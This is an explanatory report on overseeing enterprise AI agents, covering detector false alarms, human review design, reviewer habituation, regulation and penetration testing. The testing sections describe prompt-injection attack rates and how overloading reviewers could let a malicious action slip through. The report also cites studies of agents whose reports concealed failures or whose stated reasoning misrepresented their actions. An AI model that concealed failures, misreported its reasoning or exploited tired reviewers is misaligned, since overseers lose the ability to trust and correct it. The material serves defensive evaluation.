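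Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculated the same effect for detectors they had tested on agent runs. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, one detector would have a precision of only 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one, if attackers had hijacked 2% of runs. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many normal runs resembled attacks. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, so the precision reported in such tests is a poor guide to precision in everyday use.

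The same problem arises in detecting failures of customer-service agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% on runs of which 87% were failures. It concludes that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates, and that organisations should set the threshold by the number of alerts their staff can handle.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of these, or between 2 and 13 a day, corresponded to successful attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity turned out to have a business reason.

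### Combining and ranking alerts

Adding more signals can increase false alarms. If seven independent detectors each flag 10% of normal sessions, 52% of normal sessions will be flagged by at least one (1 − 0.9⁷). Srivastava and Paul measured 47% for their seven, presumably because their detectors flagged the same sessions more often than independent ones would. They therefore combined the signals into one score and set a single threshold on it.

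A company can also require two signals before it raises an alert. Suppose a supplier signal flags 5% of normal runs and 80% of abnormal ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the workflow detector. Requiring both signals would leave 35 of the 699 false alerts in the example and 7 or 8 of the 9 true ones, raising precision from 1.3% to about 18%. In practice the errors often coincide, since a purchase from a new supplier can produce both an unfamiliar workflow and a large first payment, so the second signal would remove fewer false alerts.

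Accountants face a similar problem because the fixed tests they run on ledgers often produce very long lists of flagged entries. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) are experimenting with machine learning to shorten those lists, so far on synthetic data, in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*.

Ranking alerts by value at risk puts the expensive mistakes first. The simplest measure is the chance that an alert is real multiplied by the amount the company could lose. At a precision of 1.3%, an alert about a £60,000 order has an expected loss of about £790, and one about a £40 order has an expected loss of 53p. If a check costs £10 of staff time, it pays for itself only on orders above roughly £760. In the extreme case, from Srivastava and Paul's data, the median payment was $0.007 and a human review cost 143 times as much.

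The value used to rank an alert should include related orders. Otherwise, splitting a purchase into small orders would move it to the bottom of the list. A clinic would rank alerts by the possible harm to the patient, because a low value in pounds is no reason to ignore one.

The top of a ranking can also consist mostly of one type of anomaly. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five types of anomaly in real company ledgers. On the largest ledger, which had about 280,000 entries, three detectors had an average of 98 anomalies among their first 100 entries, but at least 95.8 of these were entries in an account that nobody had used before. An auditor with time for 100 entries would have learned almost nothing about the other four risks. A different detector found about a third as many anomalies, but they covered several types.

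Feedback from reviewers didn't solve this. On a public synthetic ledger with eight types of anomaly, the researchers retrained a detector on the reviewers' verdicts. Anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, because the detector had learned to find more of what reviewers had already seen. A company can guard against this by reserving part of the daily list for each signal, for example ten places for changed bank details and ten for split orders.

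Not every alert has to stop a payment. Of the 708 alerts in the example, suppose 40 involve changed bank details or more than £20,000. The company could hold those 40 until someone checks them, let the other 668 payments go through and inspect a sample afterwards. Some of the nine real problems would probably be among the 668, and the company would accept that loss to avoid delaying hundreds of legitimate orders.

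A company can hold a payment only if the detector flags it before the money is sent. The detectors that Zavrak and Abbasi and colleagues tested score a run after it has finished. That can be soon enough for supplier invoices, which companies often pay days after approval, but it is too late for a refund that the agent issues during a chat.

### Slow drift and poisoned baselines

Anomaly checks that use a continually updated baseline can miss gradual changes. Suppose a supplier raises its monthly invoice by 4% each month, and the software flags any invoice more than 20% above the average of the previous three. Each invoice is only about 8% above that average, so none is flagged, even though the supplier is charging more than two and a half times the original amount after two years. A second check that compares each invoice with the original amount, using the same 20% threshold, would flag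 the fifth increase. This fixed baseline will eventually go out of date, so someone has to approve each new one.

When an agent's behaviour drifts, its permitted actions may change before it does anything forbidden. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a study of AI in finance, simulated this and compared two monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The monitor that compared the whole mix of actions with the expected mix gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation became observable, compared with 12 steps for the monitor that counted only forbidden actions. The simulation was designed so that the permitted actions changed first, so the result applies only where trouble develops that way.

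Frequent comparisons also cause false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated a month of monitoring and found that the population stability index, a common drift measure, often raised false alarms when each batch had fewer than about 200 cases. A clinic that receives 60 messages a day would do better to compare weekly batches rather than daily ones. A statistical correction for repeated tests also reduced false alarms, but it often made the detectors less sensitive to real changes.

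Srivastava and Paul warn that a patient counterparty can also deliberately shift a detector's baseline if the detector learns from the counterparty's past transactions. A supplier could send small, honest invoices until it looks reliable, or gradually make larger ones look normal. TraceAegis has a related problem, because new runs can add relationships between tools to its baseline but can't remove existing ones. If an attacked run gets into the training logs, the software will accept that run's sequence until staff rebuild the baseline without it. It is safest to learn only from runs that someone has checked, and to record which runs went into each baseline.

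### New suppliers and other legitimate changes

A new supplier has no history. Srivastava and Paul point out that an organisation can't block every payment without a history, because that would block every new customer of a payment service. The organisation can instead compare the first invoice with the contract and with other suppliers in the same category, and have someone verify the bank details before the first payment. The supplier then builds its own baseline over the next few months.

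Changes to the agent cause the same problem. If a clinic opens a nineteenth department, the structural check in TraceAegis will flag every patient sent there, since no past run contains that department. Staff can prevent this by running test cases, checking them, and adding them to the baseline before the department opens.

Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of their learned detectors reversed once fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools from the training data, so the detector that did best in the original test could become the worst after a software change. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. An organisation that buys a ready-trained detector should therefore test it on its own runs, and again after adding tools.

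Staff who see the same false alarm every day will usually want to silence it with an exclusion, such as "ignore duplicate amounts from this landlord". That is sensible for a monthly rent of £3,000, but it would also hide a second payment of the same month's rent. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that exclusions accumulate and persist in sets of detection rules. A narrower exclusion could allow one £3,000 payment a month to the verified account and expire when the lease ends.

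## When should a person decide, and does the review catch errors?

Rule checks, model judges and anomaly detectors leave some cases for a person to decide, and the organisation has to choose when that person acts. With prior approval, the software holds the agent's tool call until someone accepts it. With an objection period, the software schedules the action and carries it out unless someone stops it in time. With later review, the action takes effect at once, and staff check it afterwards, often as part of a sample.

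The choice between requiring approval and allowing objections matters most when nobody reviews the action. If a manager never opens an approval request, the order isn't placed, and someone will eventually complain that it's missing. If nobody reads the notice during an objection period, the action goes ahead. Suppose an agent prepares a company's supplier payments on Tuesday to be sent on Friday, and the accounts team can remove any payment until Friday morning. The objection period doesn't delay the payments, because the suppliers would have waited until Friday anyway. But if the person who reads the list is on leave that week, every payment goes out unread. The company can prevent this for large payments by holding them until someone has opened the list.

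Later review depends on a complete record. *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at a network equipment company, describes a hypothetical agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. The person who reads the log in the morning sees the repair but not the three other changes the agent made along the way. Any log that the agent writes itself could have the same gap. An execution trace recorded by the gateway would include every call that passed through it.

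### Choosing by the action

In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the software company MongoDB, names four factors that should decide whether a person reviews an action: its effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether it can be reversed, and how uncertain the case is. Simple arithmetic shows how three of them combine. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody corrects it, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer recognises, and *r* the share of the loss that the organisation can still recover afterwards. The average savings per action are:

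prior approval: *p* × *c* × *L*

later review: *p* × *c* × *r* × *L*

If an order for £4,000 of goods has a 2% chance of being wrong and a reviewer recognises 70% of wrong orders, review before purchase saves £56 per order on average. If the supplier accepts returns for a 10% fee, review after purchase saves £50.40, so prior review saves only £5.60 more per order and delays every order. If the goods are made to measure and can't be returned, review after purchase saves nothing.

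Uncertainty raises *p*, but an agent's stated confidence is weak evidence of how much uncertainty there is. A missing record, two conflicting documents or an alert from the anomaly detector is a better reason to involve a person.

The formula leaves out harm to people that can't sensibly be priced. Pan suggests human judgement for rejected loans, suspected fraud and large transfers to new counterparties, but thinks an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not need it. IMDA, Singapore's authority for media and digital industries, recommends in its framework for agents that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. The table applies these factors to invented cases.

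| Proposed action | Main consideration | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder £300 of paper from the usual supplier | Low value, and the supplier accepts returns | Later review of a sample |
| Refund £40 to a customer who is waiting in a chat | Low value, and a delay annoys the customer | Later review of a sample |
| Pay a week's invoices that match their orders | High total value, but several days to spare | Objection period |
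| Make a first payment of £18,000 to a new supplier | The money is hard to recover and the account is unproven | Prior approval |
| Move a patient's message down the nurse's list | Harm could follow within hours | Prior approval by a nurse |

The two low-value rows also need a limit on the running total.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose an agent asks an accounts clerk to approve a payment of £18,400 to a supplier. If the screen displays only "Invoice matches the purchase order. Recommendation: approve," the clerk must either trust it or repeat the whole check. If it instead shows the invoice's account number beside the one used for the last 11 payments, and shows that someone edited the supplier's record three days ago, the clerk can see that the numbers differ and phone the supplier.

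The second screen works because it draws on the company's records, whereas the first repeats the agent's conclusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on why people struggle to oversee agents. An agent can produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. In one cited study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. Other cited studies found agents whose reports concealed failures or whose stated reasoning didn't match what had driven their actions.

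A reviewer therefore needs at least the following:

- the exact tool call, with the recipient, item and amount as the software will execute them
- the relevant records, fetched from the source system and not retyped by the agent
- the rule or alert that sent the case to a person
- any evidence that is missing, such as a lookup that failed
- whether anyone can undo the action, and until when

The approval should cover only that exact call. If the agent changes the amount afterwards, the software should ask for approval again. It should also show related actions together, so that a manager sees three £4,800 orders as one purchase of £14,400. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and a way to correct the action or ask for more evidence.

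People who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to move towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view first. For example, a triage nurse could rate the urgency of a message before seeing the agent's rating. This takes longer, so it suits a small number of serious cases. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on the machine. A longer explanation from the agent isn't a safe substitute, because explanations can also be wrong and can increase unearned trust in the agent.

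### Approvals rise with experience

Even a good screen needs a reviewer who reads it. Public software projects keep a record of every review, which offers some evidence on whether reviewers stay careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. These people had submitted 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025. The researchers ordered each person's reviews by experience and compared the earliest tenth with the latest.

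| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22%. Comparing each reviewer's first half with the second half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because it isn't limited to the two ends of the range. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

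The researchers then looked at reviews of code written by people in the same projects. The two sets of records had 728 reviewers in common. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 points above that. The reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general. After June, there were too few reviews of human-written code to use, with only 207 in July.

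Habituation, the tendency to approve more and inspect less as requests repeat, would produce this pattern, but so would better code. The agents' developers updated them during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. To separate the two explanations, they estimated how each person's approvals changed with experience and with the calendar date. Experience had a clear association with approval and the date had almost none, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But experience and date rise together for any one person, so it is hard to isolate their effects. Reviewers may also learn to give an agent clearer tasks as they gain experience, which would improve its code.

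Yu, Jia and colleagues give more weight to the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer line comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same wrote no fewer. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers inspected changes less, but reviewers also have less to comment on when they find nothing wrong, which weakens this evidence. The median time between submission and review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes the time a change spent waiting and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The study doesn't measure how many faulty changes reviewers approved early and late, so it shows only that people approved more and commented less. Habituation is a plausible reason.

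Like these reviewers, a manager who approves an agent's purchases sees requests that look alike, most of which are fine, and can approve each with one click. But the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because the developers approved fewer than half of the changes even in the last tenth. If a manager already approves 97% of purchase requests, that rate can't rise by 14.5 points, so declining attention would have to show up elsewhere, such as in how often the manager opens the quote. Refunds are also easier to check than code when the order and the terms are on the screen. But a careless refund reviewer may never find out about a mistake, because customers rarely report a refund that is too large, whereas broken code often fails a test or annoys a user.

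An organisation can look for the same trend in its own records by tracking how long each request stays open on the screen, how often reviewers open the evidence and how approval rates change with experience. A second person can then recheck a random sample of approvals to measure the error rate, which the GitHub data lacked. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are also workplace surveillance, and that staff may start changing their behaviour to score well. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company times each review can leave the request open while reading something else.

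### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks whether sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe. The paper answers with a simulation in which no human reviewer took part. A program gave risk scores to 125 actions by coding agents, executed those below a threshold and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. That reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity, and then declines:

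reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that took effect, either because the program had executed them directly or because the reviewer had missed them.

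| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that take effect at that share | If the program escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed curve. A simulated reviewer who never tired would have caught everything at full escalation. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh and recover after a break, and nobody fitted the 0.02 or the floor of 0.2 to data from people, so the 64% figure is no guide to how much a company should escalate.

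The labels are also open to dispute. One person decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous, and three versions of a language model, acting as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, agreed only moderately when they labelled the same actions. Turan limits the argument to judgements of this kind, where people reasonably disagree and the outcome appears late. A company that can check later whether a refund was correct can measure how reliable its reviewers are instead of assuming a curve.

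The simulation also shows how a long queue could help an attacker. When the program escalated 88% of routine actions, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed below capacity, and no attack succeeded until about 100 harmless actions came first. The exact numbers again depend on the assumed curve. Still, an organisation should treat a sudden rise in approval requests as a possible sign of an attack, and not just ask reviewers to work faster.

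### Reviewers, waiting times and cost

Before it launches an agent, an organisation can calculate how many reviewers it needs. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day and passes 15% of them to a person. That makes 300 reviews, or 37.5 an hour. If each takes 6 minutes, the average amount of work in progress is:

37.5 × 6 / 60 = 3.75 reviewers

Three reviewers finish only 30 cases an hour, so the queue grows by 7.5 an hour and reaches 60 by the end of the day. Four can keep up on average, but a queue still builds whenever several requests arrive at once. The waiting times below come from Erlang C, a standard call-centre formula that assumes requests arrive at random and review times vary widely.

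| Reviewers at work | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Grows all day |
| 4 | 94% | 21 minutes |
| 5 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 63% | Less than 1 minute |

Adding a fifth reviewer cuts the average wait from 21 minutes to about 2, which matters if customers are waiting in a chat. To keep five people reviewing at a time, the company needs to employ eight if each spends five hours of an eight-hour day on reviews and the rest on breaks and other work.

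If the company assigns only three reviewers, they can keep up by cutting the average review from 6 minutes to less than 4.8, and a manager who watches only the queue may never notice the shortage. Reducing escalations is safer. At a 10% escalation rate, there are 200 reviews a day, and four reviewers can handle them without rushing, with an average wait of about a minute before each review starts.

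Reviewers can only catch errors in the cases they see. Suppose 5% of the 300 escalated requests and 1% of the other 1,700 are wrong. That gives 15 errors in the first group and 17 in the second. Reviewers who recognise 70% of the escalated errors will stop 10 or 11 of the 32, and perfect reviewers would stop 15. In this example, the company would gain more from finding out why 17 errors were never escalated than from training its reviewers to be slightly more careful.

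At £25 an hour, the 30 hours of review cost £750 a day, or 37.5p for each of the 2,000 requests. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent in a bank, and token charges 20% to 25%. For new bank accounts, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. It doesn't explain how it arrived at these figures, which exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure. Token costs are higher for tasks that need a lot of computing, such as writing code.

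If the estimate is roughly right, a bank that pays £1 in variable costs per request would save about 11p by halving its token bill and about 36p by halving its reviews. Managers will therefore be under pressure to cut reviews. McKinsey advises redesigning the work so that fewer exceptions arise and each takes less effort to review. A bank that cuts reviews without redesigning the work also saves money, at least until the missed errors come to light.

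### Keeping reviewers effective

Little direct evidence supports the usual advice for keeping reviewers attentive. Mitchell and colleagues propose many measures, drawing on research into aviation, medicine and other automated work, but test none of them with agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues also suggest remedies without testing them.

Turan's simulation supports sending fewer cases to a person, but only because it assumes that reviewers get tired. The queueing example gives a stronger reason, since every unnecessary case takes time from the others. To decide which cases to drop, a company can count how often reviewers change the outcome for each reason for escalation. Suppose a rule sends every refund over £50 to a person, and reviewers have changed only one of the last 600, compared with 4 of the last 20 payments to new bank details. The refund limit is then the clear one to raise. But reviewers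 may have changed so few refunds because they stopped reading them, so someone should recheck a sample before raising the limit. Pan adds that a company may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene there.

A company can insert known mistakes into the queue and count how many reviewers catch. Unlike approval rates, this measures attention directly. The software must block the planted cases even if a reviewer approves them. A small sample gives only a rough estimate for one person. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a margin of 20 points either way. Pooling 100 planted errors from the whole team gives a team rate with a margin of 9 points. The planted errors should also resemble the mistakes the agent really makes, because a reviewer who catches an extra zero on an invoice may still miss a changed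 account number. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training.

**Rotation.** Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend limiting how many of an agent's changes any one person reviews, and checking long runs of approvals. Among people in their data who reviewed several agents, approvals rose by about the same amount for three of the agents, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, although this comparison covers few reviewers. Moving someone from the refund agent's queue to the purchasing agent's may therefore change little. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between reviewing and doing the same work without AI. This also addresses a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: people who only supervise a machine lose the skill they need when it fails. A buyer who hasn't negotiated a price for a year may no longer recognise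 a bad one. A drawback of rotation is that a newcomer doesn't know which suppliers usually deliver late.

**Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary.** The person waiting for the forty laptops shouldn't approve the order for them. An organisation can easily break this segregation of duties by accident, because many agents ask for approval from the person who gave them the task. Reviewers also gain from approving quickly if their bonuses depend on the number of cases they close, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding careful review.

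In the same paper, Mitchell and colleagues raise a further risk, though they don't demonstrate it. If tired reviewers approve requests that read smoothly, training the agent on those approvals could teach it to write smoother requests. A company can reduce the risk by training only on decisions that a second person has checked.

### Legal and supervisory duties

Some organisations will have to show regulators that their human oversight works. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that institutions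 should meet the first part, on governance and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027, and the second, on human oversight, testing and monitoring, by 7 October 2028.

The guidelines scale the controls to the risk. AI that decides on credit or insurance needs closer scrutiny, while basic policies are enough for a tool that drafts emails (The Straits Times, *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, 2026). A bank remains responsible even if another company built the agent. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents.

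A separate framework from July 2026, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), covers what an agent may do, how software assesses a proposed action before execution, and which records the institution keeps. MAS developed it with banks and financial technology companies. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Fintech News Singapore describes it as a way to authorise an agent's actions, trigger human review and record the decision before a payment or credit approval goes through. *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, justifies automatic checks on the grounds that agents can act too fast for people to intervene in practice. A bank following SAFR would therefore rely on software for most actions and hold only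 selected ones for human review.

IMDA's framework, which covers agents in general, asks organisations to audit human oversight regularly to see whether it still works. Planted errors and rechecked samples would provide evidence for such an audit. A log of approvals would not show whether reviewers had checked anything before approving it.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. An agent that prioritises emergency patients could well count as high-risk, while one that orders stationery is unlikely to. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August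 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether a person can do it at every decision. Before the deadline, a hospital could test whether its nurses can by planting errors in the triage queue and measuring how many they catch at the end of a shift.

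## How do penetration tests show whether the controls hold?

In a penetration test, which AI developers often call red teaming, authorised testers attack the whole system, and the organisation records which control stopped each attempt. Planting errors in a triage queue, by contrast, tests only the nurses who review it.

### Testing the whole deployment

Suppose testers make 400 attempts to get a procurement agent to place an improper order, with these invented results:

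| Control | Attempts that reached it | Attempts it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Model (declined to propose the order) | 400 | 340 |
| Rule check | 60 | 44 |
| Human reviewer | 16 | 10 |
| None (order placed) | 6 | – |

The model complied with 15% of the attempts, but only 1.5% ended in an order. Testing the model alone would have overstated the risk tenfold and missed the weakest control, the reviewer, who received 16 improper orders and approved 6.

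A model's resistance to attack also depends on the system around it and on how the attack reaches it. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successful attack in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. An attack in a supplier's quote or a patient's message would be of the hidden kind.

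Some faults lie outside the model. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a Vietnamese bank's agent that screened new customers for money laundering. They ran it in shadow mode, where it processed real cases but its decisions did not take effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A badly configured rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, and a stronger model would have received the same damaged names.

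### From scope to retest

A test starts with a written scope that specifies the version of the agent, the tools and accounts it can use, the kinds of attacker to imitate (a customer, a supplier, an employee) and the systems that testers must leave alone. The organisation then lists the harms it wants to look for.

Scale AI, which tests agents for other businesses, uses a list of possible harms that it calls a harm taxonomy. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that the list usually has about 15 categories, some general and some specific to the client, such as giving bad legal advice. For each category, Scale writes examples of safe, bad and borderline output so that testers know what to count as a failure. It first runs automated prompts, which can cover many categories with little human effort, and then brings in human testers, who can follow up a half-successful attempt.

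Testing a rule with a numeric limit requires cases just above and just below that limit. Tuan and Sanyal use a structured description of an industry's regulations to generate these cases automatically, along with tests of business calculations and of deliberate attacks. Their scenarios covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements they checked, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented customer types. Their advantage over simply prompting a model for test cases was not statistically clear. Someone who knows the business still has to look for harms the scenarios miss.

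Each finding should record the attempt, the versions in use, the control that should have stopped the attempt and what changed in the organisation's records. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for automated testing services, uses software to check for those changes and disregards the testing service's own verdict. For example, if an attacker wants an agent to post private information to a group, the software looks for that information in the group's messages.

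The organisation then repairs the fault, preferably in the control that can enforce the requirement. If an agent has paid an unverified account, adding a check against the supplier register is a stronger repair than adding a sentence to the prompt. Testers repeat the original attack, try variations, and rerun ordinary tasks to see whether the repair has blocked legitimate work.

If an attack fails once when testers repeat it after a fix, that is weak evidence that the fix works, because attacks don't succeed every time. An attack that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of failing on the next attempt even if nobody has fixed anything, but only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row (0.5⁵).

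Tuan and Sanyal propose ending each test with one of three verdicts: approved, conditional or rejected. A conditional verdict might let a refund agent go live with a £50 limit while staff fix how it handles larger claims. The verdict applies only to the version tested, so a change of model, tools or rules calls for another test.

### What the success rate counts

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, but testers define both numbers in different ways. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648, so the success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The first figure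 is the better guide to how often an attack works, since participants chose which attempts to submit. IT Brew reports that Scale AI's testers made a professional services firm's agents break their rules "68% of the time" during a multi-turn task, but it doesn't say how many attempts that covers.

The result of a penetration test also depends on what counts as a successful attack. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 69 of 4,745 attacks counted as successes against one version of FORGE, the monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues. In 23 of these, FORGE had blocked the forbidden calls, but the benchmark counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts such a call, even if it is blocked. The other 46 affected only the agent's written answer. These results would therefore concern an organisation worried about misleading answers more than one worried about payments.

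**Repeated attempts.** An outsider who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts with strong attacks. The middle column shows what the formula predicts from the first result.

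| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attack. An organisation therefore needs the results for each task as well as the average. A refund task that fails on half of all attempts is an urgent problem even if nine other tasks never fail.

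Newer models resist prompt injection better, but attackers still succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reports that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15.

A fixed set of attacks shows only how a system handles those attacks. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested models with both single prompts and longer conversations, and the two methods produced different safety rankings. Testers should therefore have time to adapt their attacks. They should also know which controls are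 in place, because otherwise the test mostly measures how long they take to discover them.

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a test report should also state how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tests an agent system on the assumption that the part reading hostile text obeys it completely. Without enforced policies, the system resisted 425 of 735 attacks and completed 523 of the users' tasks. With them, it resisted all 735 attacks but completed only 351 tasks.

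To measure how much controls obstruct ordinary work, a test has to include ordinary tasks that those controls cover. In *LivePI* (2026), adding seven custom rules to a defence reduced attack success to 0%, and the defence caused little friction on a separate set of everyday tasks. But those tasks used many tools that the custom rules didn't cover, so the low friction is weak evidence of how often the rules would obstruct someone whose work involves payments or private records.

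### Zero successes in 288 attempts

Yu and colleagues tested compiled banking rules and recorded no successful attacks in 288 runs. If the true attack success rate were *p* and the runs were independent, the chance of no successes would be (1 − *p*)^288. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1.03%, so the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. Lijo's shortcut, 3/*k*, where *k* is the number of runs, gives 1.04%.

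A 1% attack success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound is also weaker when attempts resemble one another. If the 288 runs consisted of 16 groups of 18 similar attempts, the formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two independent votes would apply here too. The number of independent attempts is:

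288 / (1 + 17 × correlation within a group)

| Correlation within a group | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 288 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 17% |

When no attempt succeeds, testers can't estimate the correlation from the results, because every result is the same. They have to judge it from how they designed the test, so a report should state how many different tasks and attacks the attempts covered. When some attempts succeed, testers can allow for similarity between attempts at the same task by treating each task as a unit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a language model's benchmark scores by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks, keeping all the attempts at each task together. If no attempt succeeded, every random set would also score zero, and the method would misleadingly give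 a margin of error of zero.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker less when they are similar. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that a very small model would obey an injected instruction at least once in ten varied attempts 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% if the attacker resent the same text each time.

In the banking test, the definition of success affects the result more than statistical uncertainty does. If the eight injected payments that the rules allowed count as successful attacks, the success rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the upper bound calculated from zero successes.

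A test can also record no successful attacks when the agent has no defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small, undefended agent that ignored every injection in a set of office tasks. The tasks mostly involved reading and summarising, and the agent did only that. Attacks on the same undefended agent succeeded 19% of the time in banking and 58% of the time in a messaging system, where its tasks already required it to act. A team that tested a new defence only on the office tasks would have credited the defence with the model's own behaviour.

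### Independent competitions

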